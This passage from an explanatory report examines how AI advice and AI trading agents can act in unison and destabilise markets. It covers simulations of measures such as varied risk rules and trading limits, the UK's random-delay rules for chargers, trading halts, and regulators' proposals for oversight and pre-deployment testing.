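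There is also evidence that chatbots made private investors better informed. Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, describes a study in which private investors' trading came to resemble that of large institutions after ChatGPT's release, particularly around companies' quarterly earnings calls. He also sees this convergence of beliefs as a danger, partly because heavy selling by private investors predicted price falls that reversed within days when ChatGPT was available. These reversals suggest overreaction, though several estimates of how ChatGPT outages changed the pattern are only weakly significant.

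Professional investors who use AI seem to have avoided this convergence. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the returns of AI-driven hedge funds move together less than those of other funds. AI-driven funds also earned about 0.35 percentage points more per month than other funds run by the same adviser, although the advantage of AI funds faded after 2017. The lower correlation among AI-driven funds can be consistent with the convergence among ChatGPT users, because rival funds have good reason to use different models, while ChatGPT's users all rely on one provider.

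### Better portfolios and the market as a whole

Individual investors often make the expensive mistake of owning shares in too few companies, and AI advice can fix this. Baldinger (2026) linked AI advice to investors' actual portfolios and found that adopting it moved them towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points and reduced their losses from poor diversification. An index fund holds shares in all the companies in an index, so one company's failure does little damage.

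Other evidence supports this. Even-Tov and colleagues studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. According to He, the ban made investors' holdings more correlated with one another and their portfolios more volatile. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites a study by Rossi and Utkus of automated portfolio management services, in which the least diversified investors gained the most.

The benefit depends on what people ask for. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan asked several chatbots for stock recommendations every day and got poorly diversified portfolios that favoured companies often in the news. ChatGPT's portfolio held roughly 20 investments, with 18–20% of its money in the chipmaker Nvidia, and three rival chatbots showed a similar pattern, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026). Stanford's business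 school reported that when models were asked more general questions about money, they often suggested index funds from Vanguard or Fidelity without being asked for a product. People who ask for stock tips may therefore crowd into a few large technology companies, while people who ask how to save for retirement may end up in the same index funds.

The models tested in *One Size Fits None* (2026) gave clients moderately diversified portfolios, but these were very similar across clients. The similarity does not hurt the individual client, because a sensible portfolio is no worse when other people hold it too.

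The effect on the market depends on what these investors do next. Suppose that 1,000 people each have $10,000 in one company, spread evenly over 20 companies. Bad news about one company might cause its 50 investors to sell $500,000 of its shares. If all 1,000 people move to an index fund, that news gives them little reason to sell, and the company's price should be steadier. But if they all ask an assistant about a frightening economic forecast and it advises them to sell, they will sell $10 million in a day, $500,000 in each of the 20 companies. If it advises them to hold, as advisers usually tell people with index funds, the market may be steadier than it was when they chose shares for themselves.

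A shift of 7.6 percentage points towards index funds is consistent with either outcome. Comparing investors who use AI with investors who don't can't distinguish the two outcomes, because both groups trade at the same prices. If the AI users' selling lowered the whole market by 5%, people who had never used a chatbot would also lose 5% on their index funds, and the comparison would show no difference.

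## Measures against synchronised behaviour

There are four ways to keep AI agents from doing harm together: make them less alike, spread their actions over time, change the signal they share, or give the system a way to stop. The support for these measures ranges from long use in real markets to a single simulation:

| Measure | What it changes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| More AI providers | Similarity | Simulation |
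| Varied risk rules | Similarity | Simulation |
| Orders spread over several days | Timing | Simulation |
| Random delays in car chargers | Timing | In use, effect on the grid unknown |
| Warning only some agents | Shared signal | Experiment with language models |
| Limit on agents' total trading | Ability to stop | Simulation |
| Trading halts | Ability to stop | In use, with studies of real halts |

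### Varied rules and varied providers

Saurabh Kohli tested several measures in the simulation of AI wealth managers, with agents holding 5% of the market. Each test compared pairs of runs that had the same underlying returns, clients and opinions, so any difference came from the measure and not from a luckier history. The outcome was the tail loss, the size of the rare five-day falls that agents cause:

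| Measure | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Random noise added to agents' opinions (strongest version) | +12% (±4) |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limit on agents' total trading | −35% (±4) |
| Varied risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Varying the rules means giving clients different volatility targets, loss limits and ways of measuring risk, while still giving every client a limit. Suppose 1,000 agents all sell when volatility reaches 20%. If their thresholds instead range evenly from 15% to 25%, a rise in volatility from 18% to 20% makes only 200 of them sell.

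When agents' combined orders exceed 20% of a day's volume, the trading limit caps them at 10%. The limit applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when used with the other two measures, because they had already spread out most of the selling. The effects of the three measures overlap. If they had been independent, the combined reduction would have been about 76%.

The combination cut tail losses by 59–70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients, but the estimates under those assumptions ranged from a loss of about 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7. The agents follow fixed rules and no other investors anticipate their sales, so results could differ with language models and strategic traders.

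Adding noise to agents' opinions made matters worse because the agents traded on the noise. With the strongest noise, they replaced their clients' portfolios about 11 times a year, and clients lost the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points of return annually. Randomness seems to help when it affects the timing of an agent's actions, but not when it affects the agent's beliefs.

Adding more providers didn't reduce the tail loss, because the risk rules caused most of the selling, whichever model an agent used. Provider diversity did limit the damage when a single provider failed, because the error never reached the other providers' clients. The peak fall was 19 basis points when the failed provider was one of ten equal providers, and 105 basis points when it served 80% of agents.

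Having ten providers also creates ten chances of a failure. If each were equally likely to fail, ten separate failures would cause falls totalling 190 basis points, more than the fall from a single failure of the dominant provider. Diversity therefore mainly replaces a rare large fall with more frequent small ones. That is probably an improvement in a market where large falls drive buyers away, but it won't necessarily reduce the total damage.

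### Selling more slowly

Whether it is better to vary the rules or to slow the selling depends on the rule. Kohli ran versions in which every agent followed the same type, with agents holding 10% of the market:

| Type of rule | Varied rules | Orders spread over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility target | −65% (±20) | −19% (±14) |
| Loss limit | −8% (±12) | −34% (±17) |

Kohli's simplified theory had predicted the opposite pattern. Slower selling can do little about volatility from outside news, which every agent sees anyway. Loss limits force large sales at once, so spreading them out gives buyers time to return and triggers fewer further limits. Clients' loss limits were already staggered because their portfolios carried different amounts of risk. The wave-damping car on the ring track relied on a similar principle.

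Kohli made every agent sell more slowly. If only one platform did this, its clients might still be selling after its rivals' clients had finished, so the measure may need a common rule to last.

### Random delays in car chargers

Many drivers set their electric cars to charge when electricity becomes cheap, so a tariff that changes at midnight could switch on thousands of chargers at once. To prevent this, the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home and workplace chargers in Britain to wait, by default, for a random time of up to 10 minutes before they start charging or change their rate. The chargers must also be capable of a delay of up to 30 minutes, which an operator can set remotely.

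If 100,000 chargers each draw 7 kilowatts, switching them on together adds 700 megawatts to demand. If delays spread their start times evenly over 10 minutes, demand grows by about 1.2 megawatts a second, which gives power stations and batteries time to respond. Demand still reaches 700 megawatts, so the delays prevent a sudden jump but don't limit how many cars charge at the same time.

The rule lets owners cancel the delay. The government intended each cancellation to cover only one charging session, but some companies let users turn the delay off permanently, according to the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025). The rule's draft replacement, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, would restore the delay at the next use and extend it to heat pumps and home batteries. The consultation also proposed guidance on random restarts after a power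 cut, when many appliances could otherwise come back on together. As of June 2026, the government appeared not to have published its response.

Chargers are exempt from the delay while a company controls them directly to help balance the grid. The exemption makes sense because a grid operator needs a fast and predictable response, but it also means that a fault at such a company could switch thousands of chargers on or off at once. In *Smart Secure Electricity Systems*, the energy regulator Ofgem describes its plan to license these companies, with rules expected by March 2027.

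Nobody seems to have measured the delay's effect on the grid. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) studied how companies and drivers responded to the regulations. It described the use of features such as the random delay as "immature" and found that drivers were more likely to ignore them than to override them. A delay that is on by default works best when drivers ignore it, although most smart features need drivers to engage with them. The UK government's *Electric vehicle smart charging process evaluation* reports that, according to manufacturers, only 54% of new charger models released in late 2022 had the delay, though general compliance with the rules was much higher by early 2023.

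Testing one charger at a time could also miss a serious fault. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *A Study on Developing Options for Assessing Compliance* (2025) suggests collecting many delays and checking statistically whether their order looks random. A charger could pass this test and still produce the same sequence of delays as every other charger of its model, if the manufacturer started every charger's random-number generator from the same value. An inspector would have to compare several chargers to detect this.

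### Changing the shared signal

Electricity suppliers could also change the signal itself by starting the cheap rate at different times in different homes. The evidence for this kind of measure is mostly experimental. In the two-road game, warning roughly a quarter of the agents produced less congestion than warning all or none of them, but the best fraction depended on how strongly each type of agent reacted.

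An outside signal, such as a false headline, is harder to vary because no operator controls who sees it. When the same pessimistic error reached every provider's agents, Kohli's combination of measures also reduced the resulting fall, from 122 to 64 basis points, even though the agents still shared the error. Limiting how agents act on a belief may therefore be more practical than trying to make their beliefs differ.

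### How trading halts work

A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares. In the United States, it lasts 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends the day's trading (MarketBeat, 2020). In the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell 9.2%, but no halt occurred because the first threshold was then a 10% fall in that index. Regulators later tightened the thresholds, according to *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), by the American stock exchange IEX.

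A single-stock halt pauses trading in one company's shares. American exchanges generally keep a large company's share price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. These bands would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture in 2010.

Both kinds of halt stop buyers and sellers together, unlike the pauses that trading firms had programmed for themselves in 2010, which removed buyers while other people's orders to sell kept arriving. But a halt doesn't remove an agent's reason for selling. An agent that must halve its client's holdings will still have to do so 15 minutes later, unless new buyers have raised the price or its owner has changed the rule. Halts also do nothing about smaller falls, including nearly all of those that Kohli's agents caused.

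### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

An investor who expects a trading halt may sell early to avoid being locked in. If many do, their selling pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers the halt, which researchers call the magnet effect. China offers the best-known example. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) recounts that the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016, after sharp falls the year before. Trading paused for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended for the day after 7%. Prices reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities dropped the system. Anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had to hurry, because a further fall of only two percentage points would end trading for the day.

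According to MIT Sloan, finance professor Hui Chen found that volatility, trading and the risk of further falls all increase as the market nears the threshold for a trading halt, with volatility rising fastest just before it. This fits a magnet effect, but alarming news usually precedes a 6% fall and would also make the market volatile. Chen recommends basing thresholds on normal volatility, because a halt that is too easy to trigger could backfire.

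Studies of the four American trading halts in March 2020 found mixed effects. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found from detailed trading records that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to sell. Afterwards, selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after reopening, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most. The papers may differ on trading costs because they compare different periods.

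The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold. But it also cited the New York Stock Exchange, which observed that on three of the four days the market then stayed near the 7% level for most of the day. If fear of the halt had caused much of the fall, prices should have recovered once the halt ended.

A halt set well outside normal daily movements probably doesn't cause a rush, but the evidence is weak because it comes from four halts within ten days of the same crisis. It is also a poor guide to language-model agents, which could all know the threshold and calculate how close the market was to it. A simulated market could test this by running the same agents with and without a halt.

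### What financial authorities propose

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility. She discussed checking whether markets are resilient enough and raised two other possible remedies. Developers might build public policy goals into agents' objectives, and authorities might need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a market when faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

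Breeden offered these as ideas for research to explore. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden was more cautious, saying that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability "may be needed".

A kill switch would also stop the agents that were buying, so an authority would need to know how much of the remaining demand came from them. An agent that held on to falling shares to steady the market might fail the client who had asked it to limit losses. Varied risk rules largely avoid this conflict because each client keeps some protection.

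An authority would also need to see agents' combined trades, which no single firm can see. Kohli proposes that platforms report only totals, with enough random noise to hide any one client's trades. In the simulation, a trading limit based on these totals worked as well as one based on exact figures when there were 10 million clients. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days.

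The Bank is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The researchers plan to compare the models with rule-based agents, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, and test interventions. The project was still under way in June 2026.

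The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, opened a consultation on 10 June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Good practice within firms may not be enough, since portfolio insurance was sensible for each fund that used it. According to Kohli, the Board, the International Monetary Fund and other bodies had identified herding and concentration as possible threats to stability by 2024.

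### The case for waiting

In 2026, the British parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this, citing its scenario analysis and simulations of herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). There are good reasons to wait before imposing rules. No official investigation appears to have blamed language-model agents for a crash, and Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

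Early rules may also target the wrong thing. A regulator worried about similar models might require more providers, which did not reduce market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation, or more randomness, which could increase it. Rules also burden companies. Most of those interviewed for the evaluation of Britain's charger regulations found it difficult to comply, and one had left the market.

Waiting is risky because harm may come with little warning. In Kohli's simulation, volatility barely changed as the agents' share rose to 15%, but the agents' tail losses more than tripled. Products also outlast the rules under which companies sold them, so a charger that lets its owner permanently turn off the delay may stay in use for years. It therefore makes sense to start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as collecting data on agents' combined trades and varying the default settings of risk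 rules. Market-wide kill switches and limits on the number of agents can wait for stronger evidence.

### Testing a population before deployment

A developer can learn some of this before release by testing a whole population of agents. There seems to be no agreed standard for such a test, but earlier experiments suggest what it should vary:

| What to vary | Settings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent share | Small steps, to well above the expected share | In the two-road game, trouble appeared at 75% but not at 25% or 50% |
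| Model mix | One model, the expected mix, and several in equal shares | Models that are stable alone can follow a trend when mixed |
| Shared signal | None, accurate, false and alarming, sent to some agents or all | Agents that correct prices with good information can distort them with bad |
| Other participants | People or realistic traders, with normal and reduced demand | The critical share falls when buyers leave |

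The number of agents should also vary separately from their share, since larger groups can behave differently even when the share stays at 100%.

One warning sign is harm that grows faster than the agent share. Kohli's main simulation did not show this, since doubling the share raised the tail loss by only about 39%. Wang and Saxena's market clearly did, because doubling the number of agents from 100 to 200 raised the crash rate from 2% to 92%. A developer should also worry if most agents keep making the same harmful choice, even when their actions show little correlation, or if the harm continues after the signal that caused it has gone.

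When a test finds a critical share, the safe limit is well below it. In the loop-gain model, the critical share is proportional to the market's depth, so a limit set at half the measured critical share protects only against losing up to half of that depth. In 2010, standing orders to buy the E-mini fell to less than 1% of their morning level, a drop too large for any reasonable margin to cover.

Detecting rare failures also requires many runs. Five runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1%. Six agent shares, three model mixes and four signals make 72 combinations, which would need more than 21,000 runs at that standard. A developer could save money by running each combination a few times and then concentrating on those near a sudden change in results, but might then miss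 a rare failure elsewhere.

After release, supervisors could check whether the agents behave as they did in the test. Kohli's fragility index combines how much agents' total trades vary, how volatile the market is and how far trades move prices. In simulated economies that Kohli had not used to fit it, the index explained 56% of the variation in the logarithm of later tail losses, while the agent share explained 23% and provider concentration explained none. The index's average error was 39 basis points, compared with a typical loss of 87, so it is better at ranking risks than at predicting the size of a loss. If the index rises faster than expected from the test, something the test left out may be making the agents act together, and the operator can stop adding agents while it looks for the cause.
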